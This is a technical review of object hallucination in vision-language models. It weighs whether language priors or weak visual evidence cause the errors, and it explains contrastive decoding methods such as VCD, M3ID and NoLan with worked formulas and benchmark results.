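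PMI(a, b) = ln [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how much more often two objects appear together than they would by chance. If 5% of images contain a baseball bat, 10% contain a baseball cap and 4% contain both, the pair is eight times as common as chance would predict, and the PMI is ln 8, or about 2.1. For each image, the researchers scored each absent object by adding up its PMI with every object present, then picked the one with the highest total. For one photograph of a baseball game, this was a baseball cap.

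The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the set built from MSCOCO's object labels. The last column is for questions that assume the absent object is present.

| Model | Present object | Random absent object | Likely absent object | Likely absent object, presupposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 92.5 | 97.9 | 86.8 | 59.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 94.0 | 97.2 | 81.5 | 64.8 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 98.6 | 94.1 | 64.9 | 41.6 |
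| Molmo-7B-D | 97.5 | 85.6 | 61.2 | 29.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 94.8 | 91.1 | 54.6 | 6.3 |

Accuracy on absent objects that fit the scene was 8 to 38 points lower than the average for the two easier kinds of question. Khayatan and colleagues take the high scores on the easier questions as a sign that vision is working and attribute the drop to learned associations. But objects that fit a scene can also be harder to rule out by sight. In the baseball photograph, even the researchers' dedicated object detector initially reported a cap, which a later check removed.

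### Questions that presuppose the object

HalluScope's fourth question about each image asks for a detail of the absent object, such as "What logo appears on the baseball cap worn by the batter?" An answer is correct only if it rejects the assumption that there is a cap. All five models did worse on these questions than when asked directly whether the object was there. InternVL3.5-8B's score fell from 64.9% to 41.6%, and LLaVA-1.5-7B almost always answered as if the object were there.

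This is the clearest case of text outweighing the image. Both questions are about the same object in the same picture, so the vision encoder provides the same information for each. If a model answers that there is no cap and then describes the logo on it, the wording of the question must have caused the contradiction.

However, the effect may have little to do with expectations about which objects appear together. A model trained to follow instructions may go along with a user's assumption. The two kinds of question also differ in format, since one requires a yes or no and the other an open answer, which a separate language model judged. The score of 6.3% is therefore better evidence of how LLaVA-1.5 handles misleading questions than of how often it would invent a cap unprompted.

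### Common sense against the picture

Priors can also conflict with what an image shows about an object that is present. In *When Model Priors Conflict with Visual Evidence*, Chen, Hu and Luo (2026) asked Qwen3-VL-32B and LLaVA-1.6-34B, which are larger than most models in this literature, the same question about matched pairs of images, such as a dog with one head and a dog with two. They also scored the possible answers without any image to see which one each model preferred. When the models were wrong about an unusual image, they tended to give the answer they had preferred without the image, especially in questions about counts and relations.

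Overriding priors would produce errors in this direction, but so would poor vision. A model that could not make out the second head would also fall back on "one". More informative is what happened when Chen and colleagues subtracted the prior from the scores:

s_C(y) = s_I(y) − λ s_P(y)

Here s_I is the score of a candidate answer y with the image, s_P is its score without the image, and λ sets how much of s_P to subtract from s_I. They shifted each set of scores to average zero. Suppose that, for the dog with two heads, the scores with the image are 0.2 for "one" and −0.2 for "two", and the scores without it are 0.5 and −0.5. If λ is 0.5, the corrected scores are −0.05 and 0.05, and the answer changes to "two".

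The same subtraction can cause errors when the prior is right. For the ordinary dog, the scores with the image might be 0.8 for "one" and −0.8 for "two". With a λ of 0.5, "one" still scores well above "two", but with a λ of 2 the corrected scores are −0.2 for "one" and 0.2 for "two", so the model answers that the dog has two heads.

Chen and colleagues therefore adjusted λ to each question and changed an answer only when the corrected scores strongly supported another one. On 230 multiple-choice questions about unusual images, this corrected 21 of Qwen's answers and made 3 right answers wrong, raising accuracy by 7.8 percentage points. LLaVA's accuracy rose by 7.0 points. Accuracy on the matching ordinary images changed by less than half a point. When the researchers rescored the answers without subtracting the prior, accuracy on the unusual images fell, so the gain did not come from rescoring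 alone. In the corrected cases, the image had given the right answer some support, but the prior had kept the model from choosing it. These cases make up less than a tenth of the questions, however, and the researchers call the score without an image a proxy for the prior.

### Information that goes unused

Fang and colleagues measured priors with sentences such as "Some women are playing __ on the beach". They also asked the models directly about the picture, in this case whether anyone was playing soccer, whether the women were playing soccer and whether the women were playing volleyball. Among items where the model's guess from the text alone was wrong, they compared cases where it kept that guess after receiving the image with cases where it corrected it.

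When models kept the wrong guess, they had often failed to recognise what was in the picture. Qwen2.5-VL 7B detected the correct object or activity in 64.1% of these cases, compared with 78.2% of the cases it corrected. It rejected the misleading alternatives, such as women playing volleyball, in 25.6% of the uncorrected cases and 57.6% of the corrected ones. The prior that affects the sentence may also affect answers about these alternatives, so errors there do not necessarily reflect poor vision alone. The gap in detecting the correct object or activity is harder to explain this way, and it suggests that visual evidence is also weak in many cases where the prior appears to override it.

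When a model answered all the questions about the picture correctly, the language prior seldom overrode the visual evidence. Fang and colleagues separated out items on which the model, given only the text, assigned its wrong guess at least 99 times the probability of the true word. Accuracy on these items was 1.8 to 7.8 percentage points lower than on items with weaker priors, depending on the model, but all five models still completed about 90% to 96% of them correctly.

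The prior sometimes changed the model's answer when the researchers reworded sentences slightly to weaken it while leaving the visual information the same, for example by replacing "holding up to her" with "holding in front of her". They selected these 500 pairs to show that such cases exist, so the pairs can't be used to estimate how common such cases are. Any rewording also changes more than the prior. The researchers also report that larger models more often used the image to overcome a misleading prior, which suggests that simple conflicts between the two may matter less as models improve.

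Zhou (2026), in *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence*, found a much wider gap between available and used information in a related task, judging whether a construction worker is in danger of being hit by an excavator. Zhou made 355 pairs of images by pasting the same worker into the same scene, once near the excavator and once far from it. Qwen2.5-VL-7B called 84.8% of the near scenes and 76.1% of the far scenes hazardous. InternVL3.5-8B called every scene hazardous.

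Both models nevertheless had information about the distance. A linear probe could tell near from far scenes with an AUROC of 0.82 for Qwen and 0.91 for InternVL. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen near scene scores higher than a randomly chosen far one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models' own hazard scores reached only 0.68 and 0.63. In 58.6% of Qwen's false alarms, probes detected both the worker and the machine and correctly classified them as far apart.

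Having a worker and an excavator in the same picture affected Qwen's answers more than twice as much as the distance between them. Without a worker, Qwen called only 11% of the scenes hazardous. Adding a worker far from the excavator raised its score for "HAZARD" over "SAFE" by 1.48 on average, and moving the worker close raised it by only another 0.62. The ratio between these two effects was similar for InternVL, but InternVL also called every scene without a worker hazardous, so some of its false alarms may reflect a general tendency to give warnings.

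Zhou then used the probe's reading to correct Qwen's decisions. This raised the share of far scenes that Qwen cleared from 36% to 58%, with no change in the rate of detecting real hazards. Changing only the warning threshold did not work as well, so the information read by the probe was good enough to improve Qwen's answers when it was used.

This worked only on the edited images. The same distance probe's AUROC fell to 0.52, little better than guessing, on 140 unedited photographs that each showed a worker and an excavator. Qwen judged only 8 of the 70 safe scenes in that set to be safe. In real photographs, then, the model may be overriding distance information it has encoded, or it may not have encoded that information.

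## The view that the visual evidence is weak or badly used

The rival explanation of object hallucination is that the model has too little usable visual evidence to outweigh even a modest prior, as may have happened with Zhou's unedited photographs. The vision encoder could lose or distort the information, or the language model could fail to use information that is present in the image tokens.

### Errors that start in the encoder

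Ren and colleagues' own test gives the encoder explanation some support, since CLIP accepted most of the objects that LLaVA had invented. In *Perceptual Hallucination in Vision–Language Models*, Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026) looked for encoder errors using 2,671 pairs of document images, each made up of an original and a damaged copy. They call it perceptual hallucination when a model reports information as if it had read it, although the evidence is missing or damaged. For example, a model might give a figure for the total on an invoice even though a stain covers it. Every model they tested hallucinated like this, more often with numbers than with text.

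To find out where these errors arise, they used activation patching. A researcher runs the model on two versions of an input, such as a clean image and a corrupted one, and stores the activations from the clean run. The researcher then repeats the corrupted run, but replaces the activations of one component with the stored ones. If the answer moves back towards that of the clean run, the component carries information that affects the answer. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, measure the size of this indirect effect (IE) with two formulas:

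Δ = z(correct) − z(incorrect)

IE = Δ(patched) − Δ(corrupted)

Here z is the logit of an answer. Suppose Δ is 3 with the clean image and −1 with the corrupted one, a drop of 4. If restoring one component raises Δ from −1 to 1, that component's indirect effect is 2, or half the drop.

Hwang and colleagues found a strong association between hallucinations and errors in the vision encoder, which could then grow as the model generated text. But encoder errors are unavoidable when a document is damaged, for example when a stain covers the total. The hallucination happens when the model gives a figure instead of reporting that it cannot read one, and a language prior could still cause that. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite*, a study published by Amazon Science, found that models tend to correct imperfect text instead of transcribing it, which is consistent with a strong prior. The higher hallucination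 rate for numbers fits either explanation, because a reader can often restore a missing word from context but rarely a missing digit.

In *Watch Closely*, Ma, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of object size with three pictures of a person and a car, in which the car became smaller and the person stayed the same size. The logit for "car" fell almost in line with the car's area, while the logit for "person" hardly changed. The researchers conclude that the encoder is less sensitive to small objects. However, three pictures are very little evidence for a general rule, and the logits are the output of the whole system, not of the encoder alone. A smaller car also covers fewer patches, so the language model receives fewer image tokens about it and could fail to use them even if the encoder had represented every patch perfectly.

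Ma and colleagues then changed the start of the prompt from "In this picture" to "On the road". With the smallest car, this raised the logit for "car" considerably, and it had the same effect with a blank image. Weak visual evidence and a strong prior were both affecting the same word. Their correction therefore adds the model's scores for a version of the picture that contains only some of the objects, and subtracts its scores for a blank image. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on the adversarial version of POPE rose from 81.1% to 83.3%, but this figure does not show how much the addition and the subtraction each contributed.

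Some hallucinations depend on a very small part of the image. *Hallucinatory Image Tokens* (2025) reports that removing about 1.5% of the image tokens, which would be eight or nine of the 576 in LLaVA-1.5, greatly reduces object hallucination across several models and datasets. A prior that came from the text alone would not depend on a few patches, but a prior triggered by a recognised object could. If the model expects a microwave because it has recognised an oven, removing the tokens that show the oven would remove the reason for that expectation.

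### Patching inside the language model

Liu and colleagues used patching to argue that visual evidence is not the problem. They tested five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 1,000 adversarial POPE questions each. They added enough noise to the image tokens to reduce accuracy to chance, then restored one component of one layer at a time. They assigned a component to the "visual grounding pathway" if its indirect effect was larger when the model answered correctly, and to the "hallucination pathway" if the effect was larger when the model hallucinated.

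In the grounding pathway, 61% to 83% of the effects favoured the right answer when the models answered correctly, compared with only 21% to 33% when they hallucinated. Liu and colleagues conclude that when the models hallucinate, the grounding components have come to follow the model's non-visual expectations, and that the visual evidence is neither missing nor weak.

The reversal doesn't rule out an encoder error, because when the model hallucinates, the clean run ends in the wrong answer. Restoring part of that run should push the model towards the wrong answer regardless of where the error began. If the encoder had represented a shadow as a chair, the image tokens would carry that error into the language model, and the grounding components would pass it on correctly. The researchers patched only the language model, so they could not distinguish this case from one in which a language prior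 caused the error.

They also reduced the output of the hallucination pathway while the models answered new questions. Hallucinations fell by 40% to 76%, and accuracy fell by two percentage points or less. Reducing the output of random components did not help. This shows that processing inside the language model contributes to the errors. But some of the numbers are small. For example, LLaVA-1.6's hallucination rate fell from 5% to 3% on a test of 400 questions, a difference of at most eight answers. The models may also have just become more reluctant to say "Yes".

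### How much attention the image receives

Even if the encoder works well, the language model can only use what attention brings in from the image tokens. The weight that position t gives to position j is

α_tj = exp(q_t · k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q_t · k_m / √d)

where q_t and k_j are vectors computed from the two positions, d is their length, and the sum covers all positions that t may draw on. Each layer has several attention heads, which compute such weights in parallel. To measure how much attention a word gives to the image, researchers add up its weights over all image tokens and average the result over heads and layers. If the weights for "fork" add up to 0.3, the image receives 30% of the attention.

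Since attention weights always add up to 1, each new token of text can reduce the share left for the image. If 576 image tokens and 100 text tokens all had equal weights, the image would receive 85% of the attention. After another 500 tokens of text, it would receive 49%. Real weights are far from equal, but they are subject to the same constraint. Ma and colleagues describe the declining share of image information as a characteristic of models that write one token at a time. Ren and colleagues' finding that the image affects later tokens less is consistent with this.

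A smaller share does not necessarily mean that the model has lost information, because earlier words may already carry it. *CausalLens* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a separate decline across layers, with visual signals strong in the early layers and fading quickly afterwards. This could also mean that the model has lost the information or that it has already combined it with the text.

Some of the attention that does go to the image is also of little use. An attention sink is a token that receives a lot of attention but carries little content. *DAMRO* (Gong, Ming et al., 2024) found attention sinks in LLaVA-1.5's vision encoder, usually in the background of the image. Three of them received more than 99% of the encoder's attention. Such tokens contain a little information about the whole image but very little about their own patches.

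The language model tends to give extra weight to the same positions. In one example, its attention for the word "plant" fell on a real potted plant, while its attention for an invented clock fell mainly on these background tokens. Across 1,000 images, the three tokens received 6.05% of the image attention for hallucinated objects and 5.51% for real ones, both more than ten times an equal share of about 0.5%. Sinks therefore waste almost as much attention for real objects as for invented ones, and probably explain few hallucinations by themselves.

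### Increasing attention to the image

If models hallucinate because they give the image too little attention, increasing that attention should help. In *ClearSight*, Yin, Si and Wang (2025) first looked for the layers where an increase would matter most. Using 500 POPE questions and LLaVA-1.5-7B, they combined each attention weight with a measure of how much changing it would affect the model's error. Information passed from the image to the words of the question mainly in layers 8 to 15. In these layers, the question's words gave much less attention to the image than to one another or to the system prompt, the standing instructions before the conversation.

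Their method changes the raw attention scores in these layers before softmax turns them into weights. If Z is the original score, the new score is

(1 + a) Z for image tokens

(1 − b) Z for tokens in the system prompt

where a and b set the strength of the change. Suppose an image token and a system token both have a score of 2, so that they share the attention equally. With a = 0.15 and b = 0.1, their scores become 2.3 and 1.8, and the image token receives 62% of the attention. The formula assumes that scores are positive, since multiplying a negative score by 1.15 would reduce the token's weight. Yin and colleagues change only the half of the heads that already give the image the most attention, because changing all of them can harm the text.

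The method improved results by about 3% on POPE and 7% on MME, a broader benchmark. In one example, it corrected the colour of some grapes from green to red. It hardly affected speed, because the model still runs only once per token. Visual contrastive decoding needs a second run for each token, which raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's time per question on one benchmark from 0.141 to 0.293 seconds. Yin and colleagues report that contrastive decoding made captions worse while their own method did not, but they put the loss at about 19% in their introduction and 45% later.

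These gains show that attention to the image affects the answers, but not that too little attention caused the original errors. Yin and colleagues compared attention to the image with attention to text, and there is no reason to expect an ideal model to divide its attention equally between image and text. They did not compare correct answers with hallucinated ones.

### Equal attention to real and invented objects

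Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Attention, Different Truths*, made the missing comparison between real and invented objects. They asked LLaVA-1.5-7B to describe 500 photographs, used CHAIR to separate the two groups, and measured the image attention for each object word. Attention peaked in layers 20 to 27, where it was about the same for both groups. In the supplement, they repeated the comparison for LLaVA-1.5-13B, Shikra-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B and again found no significant difference.

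Real and hallucinated objects differed in what the logit lens decoded from the image tokens that received attention. When LLaVA wrote "suitcase" for a real suitcase, the logit lens decoded the most attended tokens as fragments such as "suit" and "lug". When LLaVA mentioned a cell phone that was not in the image, the attention fell on a blurry patch of ground, and the logit lens did not decode "phone" there.

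This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the attention explanation, but it doesn't contradict everything Yin and colleagues found. They measured attention from the question in layers 8 to 15, while Wang and colleagues measured attention from the object word in later layers. The amount of attention in earlier layers does seem to carry some information. *Devils in Middle Layers of Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) proposes a detector based on total attention to the image, which Wang and colleagues tested with layers 5 to 18. In that test, it found 72% of the hallucinated objects, and 65% of the objects it flagged were hallucinated. According to the paper that proposed it, the detector may work less well on models such as Shikra, which give the image a lot of attention in nearly every layer.

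Increasing attention to the image also reduced hallucination in Wang and colleagues' own comparison. A method called PAI, which amplifies attention to image tokens and subtracts the scores the model produces without the image, reduced the share of captions that mentioned an absent object from 49.8% to 29.8% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 31.4% to 24.7% for Qwen2-VL-7B. The subtraction may account for part of these reductions. More attention could also strengthen whatever evidence the image contains, even if a lack of attention did not cause the error.

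Mann, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks*, examined where attention falls instead of how much there is. They tested the common assumption that a model is more likely to be right when its attention is concentrated on a few parts of the image. One of their measures was entropy:

H = −Σ p_i ln p_i

Here p_i is the share of image attention that falls on patch i. With four patches, H is 0 if one patch receives all the attention and ln 4, or about 1.39, if all four receive equal shares. On 3,090 questions put to LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B, correctness had a correlation of −0.012 with entropy and 0.001 with the number of separate clusters of attention.

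Hiding the 30% of image patches that received the most attention lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points for LLaVA and 11.3 for PaliGemma. The models depend on the information that attention brings in, but the pattern of attention barely predicts whether they will use it correctly. Signals in the models' internal activations predicted correctness much better.

Attention is more closely related to reliability than these correlations suggest. About two-thirds of the questions were about counting or spatial relations, so the results provide little evidence about invented objects in particular. When Mann and colleagues selected the most influential attention heads in PaliGemma, attention explained up to 8% of the variation in correctness (a correlation of about 0.28). A more complex classifier trained on attention in a single model reached an AUROC of 0.725.

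### Separating a strong prior from weak evidence

The two views lead to different predictions about what happens when researchers change the image or the text. The predictions below follow from the earlier model in which evidence from the text and the image adds up in log-odds.

| Test | If a strong prior overrides clear evidence | If the visual evidence is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Make the relevant part of the image larger or sharper and keep the text | The error usually remains | The error becomes rarer |
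| Make the text neutral and keep the image | The model confidently gives the right answer | The model becomes unsure |
| Use a probe to read the image tokens | The probe detects that the object is absent | The probe cannot tell |

Most experiments have used only one of these tests. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) keeps an unusually coloured object in the image and changes only whether the prompt calls for an answer based on the picture or on general knowledge. Patching activations between the two runs shows which components affect the choice between the two sources. Because the image is the same in both runs, a difference between them cannot come from the encoder, and the method cannot measure how clear the visual evidence was.

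In *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision–Language Models*, Rudman, Golovanevsky and colleagues gave models prompts that misstated the number of objects in an image, such as a request to describe four waterlilies when the picture showed three. The models often corrected the number when there were few objects, but they increasingly went along with the prompt as more objects made the image harder.

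A prior of constant strength could produce this pattern. Suppose the prompt always adds 2 to the log-odds of the false number, while the image subtracts 4 when there are three flowers but only 1 when there are nine. The model would accept the false number 12% of the time with three flowers and 73% of the time with nine. The prompt would be necessary for the error in both cases, but only the weaker visual evidence would explain why the error became more common. Mistakes like these have no single cause, so researchers would have to vary both the prior and the evidence to measure how much each contributes.

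Other mistakes may each have one main cause. Wang and colleagues hid the image patches that received the most attention when LLaVA-1.5-7B hallucinated an object, then had the model describe the image again. In about two-thirds of cases the object disappeared from the description, and they attribute these errors to visual uncertainty. A hallucinated bowl, for instance, depended on a round area that looked like ceramic. In the remaining cases, such as a microwave added to a kitchen, the object stayed in the description and attention moved elsewhere, which they attribute to a prior.

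The two-to-one ratio is only a rough guide. Hiding any part of an image can change the whole description, and in one example a parked car disappeared from the text along with a hallucinated bicycle. Hiding random patches of the same size would show how many objects disappear for this reason. Errors can also be misclassified in the other direction. When the model hallucinated the microwave, the logit lens decoded the attended area as "vent", and a vent above a cooker can look like a microwave.

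Their attempts to correct the errors are better evidence of two causes. Hiding the attended patches for every suspected hallucination reduced the share of captions with a false object from 49.8% to 34.2%. Replacing the model's next-word scores with logit-lens readings of the image instead reduced it to 40.8%. When the researchers hid the patches first and replaced the scores only for objects that remained, the share fell to 26.8%, so each correction removed errors that the other had left.

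Errors about an object's properties may have a different cause. Liu and colleagues suppressed the components they had identified using questions about whether objects were present. Errors about relations between objects then fell by 36% to 47% in three of the five models, but errors about attributes such as colour fell noticeably in only two, by 17% and 23%. They suggest that invented objects and relations come mainly from language priors, while wrong attributes may come from imprecise visual features. If so, weakening a model's language priors could stop it from inventing a car, but a model that calls a red car orange may need a better encoder.

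## The case for visual contrastive decoding

Leng and colleagues designed visual contrastive decoding (VCD) to weaken language priors while a model is writing, without retraining it. For each new token, the model runs once with the true image and once with a copy covered in random noise. Researchers call the second run the contrastive branch. The score of each candidate token w is then

s(w) = (1 + α) z(w) − α z′(w)

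Here z(w) is the token's logit with the true image, z′(w) is its logit with the noised image, and α sets how strongly z′(w) counts against the token. If α is 0, the formula gives ordinary decoding.

Contrastive decoding began with text-only models. According to *Delve into Visual Contrastive Decoding for Hallucination Mitigation of Large Vision-Language Models* (2024), it originally compared a strong "expert" language model with a weaker "amateur" to reduce the kinds of mistakes the amateur typically makes. VCD needs only one model, because the same model acts as the amateur when given a distorted image.

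### What the noise should leave behind

Leng and colleagues add the noise in steps. Each step shrinks the pixel values slightly and adds a little random variation, and after enough steps the picture looks like pure noise. They used 999 steps for POPE and 500 for their other benchmarks.

The method assumes that adding noise to the image removes the visual evidence and leaves mainly the model's expectations. If so, the model's output on the noisy image approximates the prior, and subtracting it removes the prior's influence from the answer.

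In the black banana example, the probability of "black" fell as the noise increased, and the model began to favour "yellow" and "green". Noise also made models more likely to hallucinate common objects and objects that usually appear with dining tables. These errors shifted towards typical colours and objects, as the assumption predicts. LLaVA-1.5's POPE scores also fell with more noise, but that would happen to any model that could no longer see the picture clearly, whatever it relied on instead.

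Suppose a model is describing the plate of broccoli with no fork, and is choosing between "plate" and "fork" with α set to 1.

| Word | Logit with the true image | Logit with the noised image | Difference | VCD score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| plate | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2 × 3.0 − 1.0 = 5.0 |
| fork | 3.2 | 3.0 | 0.2 | 2 × 3.2 − 3.0 = 3.4 |

Between these two words, the probability of "plate" rises from about 45% to about 83%. The noise removed most of the support for "plate", which had come from the picture, but hardly any of the support for "fork".

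In *CONCOR*, Chen and colleagues rewrite the formula in a way that makes the correction easier to follow:

s(w) = z(w) + α [z(w) − z′(w)]

The term in square brackets is the contrastive shift, which is how much the true image changes the token's logit. The shift is 2.0 for "plate" and 0.2 for "fork", so "plate" gains 1.8 on "fork" and goes from 0.2 behind to 1.6 ahead. Any α above about 0.11 would have put "plate" ahead. The subtraction helps the true word only if its shift is larger than the false word's.

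### The plausibility constraint

The noised run still gets grammar and common sense right, and the subtraction penalises those too. The subtraction can also promote absurd words that the noised run happens to make extremely unlikely. If "zebra" has a logit of −1.0 with the true image and −8.0 with the noised one, its VCD score is 2 × (−1.0) + 8.0 = 6.0, which is higher than the score for "plate".

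Leng and colleagues therefore adopted a plausibility constraint from earlier work on text. A token stays in the running only if

p(w) ≥ β max_v p(v)

where p is the probability with the true image and β is usually 0.1. In the example, "fork" is the most probable word, so every other word needs at least a tenth of its probability. This corresponds to a logit of at least 3.2 + ln 0.1, or about 0.9. "Plate" qualifies, but "zebra" has only about 1.5% of the probability of "fork" and drops out.

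The constraint also limits what VCD can correct. If one token has a probability above about 91%, the others share less than 9%, so none can reach a tenth of the top token's probability and the subtraction has no effect. Leng and colleagues intended this to protect straightforward choices, but it equally protects a fork where the model gives one token a 95% probability.

Leng et al. tested several values of β, which sets how strict VCD's plausibility constraint is, on the hallucination questions of MME. LLaVA-1.5 scored 565 with ordinary sampling. With VCD, it scored 577 without the constraint, 592 with a β of 0.1 and 635 with a β of 0.5. They take this as evidence that the constraint is essential, although the constraint might have raised the score with ordinary sampling too.

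### The original results

The main experiments used LLaVA-1.5, Qwen-VL and InstructBLIP, each with a language model of about 7 billion parameters. Both the baseline and VCD runs used direct sampling, but VCD sampled from the corrected distribution. The table gives accuracy on POPE's MSCOCO questions without and with VCD, averaged over five runs.

| Model | Random | Popular | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
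| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 83.3% → 87.7% | 81.9% → 85.4% | 79.0% → 80.9% |
| Qwen-VL-7B | 84.7% → 88.6% | 84.1% → 87.1% | 82.3% → 84.3% |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 80.7% → 84.5% | 78.2% → 81.5% | 75.8% → 79.6% |

Accuracy also rose for every model on questions built from two other image collections, A-OKVQA and GQA. The largest gain was 5.8 percentage points, for Qwen-VL on the popular version of GQA.

The strongest support for the method comes from InstructBLIP. Based on its published precision and recall, it wrongly answered "Yes" for about 154 of the 1,500 absent objects in the random version, down from about 267, and for about 304 in the adversarial version, down from about 410. It still said "Yes" to about 79% of the objects that were present, so it had not simply become more reluctant to say "Yes". LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL improved mainly by detecting more of the objects that were present, which is one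 reason later researchers dispute the gains.

On MME's hallucination questions, a model's score combines the percentage of questions it answers correctly with the percentage of images for which it answers both of the image's questions correctly. With VCD, InstructBLIP's total rose 18%, from 380 to 448, and LLaVA-1.5's rose from 565 to 605. Qwen-VL's rose from 587 to 597, which is well within the variation between runs. VCD did not help with every kind of question. For example, scores on object positions fell slightly for Qwen-VL and InstructBLIP.

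Leng and colleagues tested longer answers by having GPT-4V grade responses to 60 questions about 24 images. Visual contrastive decoding raised Qwen-VL's accuracy rating from 4.76 to 6.69 out of 10, LLaVA-1.5's from 3.23 to 4.15 and InstructBLIP's from 3.84 to 4.23. The ratings for detail also rose, so the models had not avoided errors by describing less. But 24 images are a small sample, and GPT-4V is also a vision-language model that hallucinates.

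The gain depended heavily on the decoding rule. On the random version of POPE, VCD raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy by 4.4 points with direct sampling but by only 1.4 points with greedy decoding, from 87.1% to 88.5%. At a temperature of 1.5, which makes sampling more random, the gain was 7.7 points.

VCD also raised the accuracy of the larger LLaVA-1.5-13B from 83.3% to 87.4%. The results for InstructBLIP-13B are harder to trust. In all three versions of POPE, its published scores with VCD match those of the 7-billion-parameter model to two decimal places, which suggests a copying error.

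### Leaving out the image

If the contrastive branch is meant to isolate the language prior, the simplest choice is to give it no image. *Multi-Modal Hallucination Control by Visual Information Grounding* (2024) introduced Multi-Modal Mutual-Information Decoding (M3ID), which takes this approach.

Without an image in the contrastive branch, the subtraction has a precise meaning. Within each run, a token's logit differs from the logarithm of its probability by a constant that is the same for every token. The constants do not affect the final probabilities, so the contrast can use log-probabilities instead:

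ln p(w | image, text) − ln p(w | text) = ln [p(w | image, text) / p(w | text)]

The contrast is how much the image raised the word's log-probability. Suppose the model gives "fork" 50% and "plate" 10% from the text alone, and adding the image changes these to 40% and 30%. The contrast is ln 0.8, or about −0.22, for "fork" and ln 3, or about 1.10, for "plate". Greedy decoding would still choose "fork", even though the image made it less likely. With an α of 1, the method multiplies each word's probability with the image by the ratio of that probability to the text-only one. The scores are 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 for "fork" and 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 for "plate", so the model writes "plate".

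The ratio is a form of pointwise mutual information, here between a word and an image. HalloScope's designers used pointwise mutual information to find objects that often appear together. Averaging the contrast over all words, weighted by their probabilities with the image, gives the KL divergence that Ren and colleagues used to compare LLaVA's answers with and without the picture. They show that averaging this divergence over images gives the mutual information between the image and the answer. This holds only if the model's output without an image equals its average output over all images. Nothing ensures this, since a missing picture may be an unusual input for a model trained to answer questions about pictures.

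M3ID also strengthens the correction as an answer gets longer, because the image tends to influence later tokens less. *CRoPS* (2026) gives the weight at token t as

α_t = (1 − e^(−λt)) / e^(−λt) = e^(λt) − 1

where λ sets how quickly the weight grows. If λ is 0.02, the weight is about 0.22 at the tenth token, 1 at the thirty-fifth and 1.7 at the fiftieth. A false object near the end of a long caption therefore receives a much stronger correction than one at the start.

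In NoLan, Ren and colleagues also use a text-only run, but they set the weight separately for each token. They first average the KL divergence in both directions to get D, then calculate

α = 0.8 [tanh(1/D) + 1]

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows, so the weight α lies between 0.8 and 1.6. It is highest when the image has hardly changed the probabilities, because Ren and colleagues found that wrong answers are more common then. In practice, the weight may not vary much. Based on their average divergences, D is 0.89 for correct answers and 0.37 for wrong ones, which gives weights of about 1.45 and 1.59. With LLaVA-1.5-7B, a simpler version with α fixed at 1 reached 86.5% accuracy on the random version of POPE, compared with 87.0% when α varied.

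Neither version of NoLan uses a plausibility constraint, so their gains cannot come from discarding improbable words. The gains could still come from making sampling less random, since the same model scored 87.1% with greedy decoding and no contrast in Leng and colleagues' tests.

### Misleading prompts and hidden objects

Other methods keep an image in the contrastive branch but make it harder to use. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models with Instruction Contrastive Decoding* (2024) leaves the image intact and changes the instruction. In the second run, its method, ICD, tells the model that it is "a confused object detector" that should give a fuzzy impression of the image. ICD then lowers the scores of words that this instruction makes more likely when it generates the final answer. The researchers used direct sampling for the baseline, as Leng and colleagues had.

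*Self-Introspective Decoding* (2024) introduces SID, whose contrastive branch keeps only the image tokens that receive the least attention. For a question about a fork, the branch might keep patches of wall and tablecloth but lose the plate. SID reselects the tokens at each step because the relevant part of the image changes as the answer develops. Its designers argue that models form false associations from these patches, and that contrasting with them targets the resulting hallucinations better than adding noise to the whole image.

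A newer method, from *Mask What Matters* (Chen, Liu and Qiu, 2026), hides the most prominent parts of the image by filling them with the image's average colour. It finds these parts by averaging the attention of several heads in the last layer of DINO, a vision network trained without human labels. Because DINO is separate from the vision-language model, the model's own biased attention cannot determine which areas are hidden.

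The default setting hides 80% of the picture, which makes the contrastive branch closer to a run without an image than to one with a single object removed. Varying the hidden share from 20% to 80% made little difference, with LLaVA-1.5-7B's F1 score on the random version of POPE staying between 89.9 and 90.5. One weakness is that the mask doesn't depend on the question. If the user asks about a small cup in a crowded kitchen, the mask might hide the table and leave the cup visible.

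None of these methods is consistently the most accurate. Ren and colleagues tested several of them on InstructBLIP using the MSCOCO questions. On the random version, ICD had the highest accuracy at 86.4%, compared with 85.7% for NoLan with variable weights and 84.5% for VCD. On the adversarial version, NoLan led with 82.4%, followed by ICD with 80.9% and VCD with 79.6%.

### Later gains and computing costs

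Studies from 2025 and 2026 continue to report improvements over ordinary decoding. Even Yin and colleagues, who criticise VCD for harming captions, measured a gain of 4% on POPE. With LLaVA-1.5-7B, VCD raised accuracy from 84.7% to 87.6% on the random version of POPE and from 77.4% to 79.4% on the adversarial version. Masking prominent areas of the image instead raised accuracy to 89.5% and 81.9%. On Qwen-VL, however, VCD added only 0.4 to 0.6 points, far less than in the original paper, while masking added about 2.

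Ren and colleagues report gains of up to 8.4 points with NoLan, the largest for InstructBLIP. In their tests of newer models on the random version of POPE, accuracy rose from 87.3% to 89.8% for Qwen2-VL-7B and from 83.7% to 88.6% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Qwen2.5-VL recognised many more of the objects that were present, but judging by its precision and recall, its false "Yes" answers also rose, from about 8 to 96 of the 1,500 questions about absent objects.

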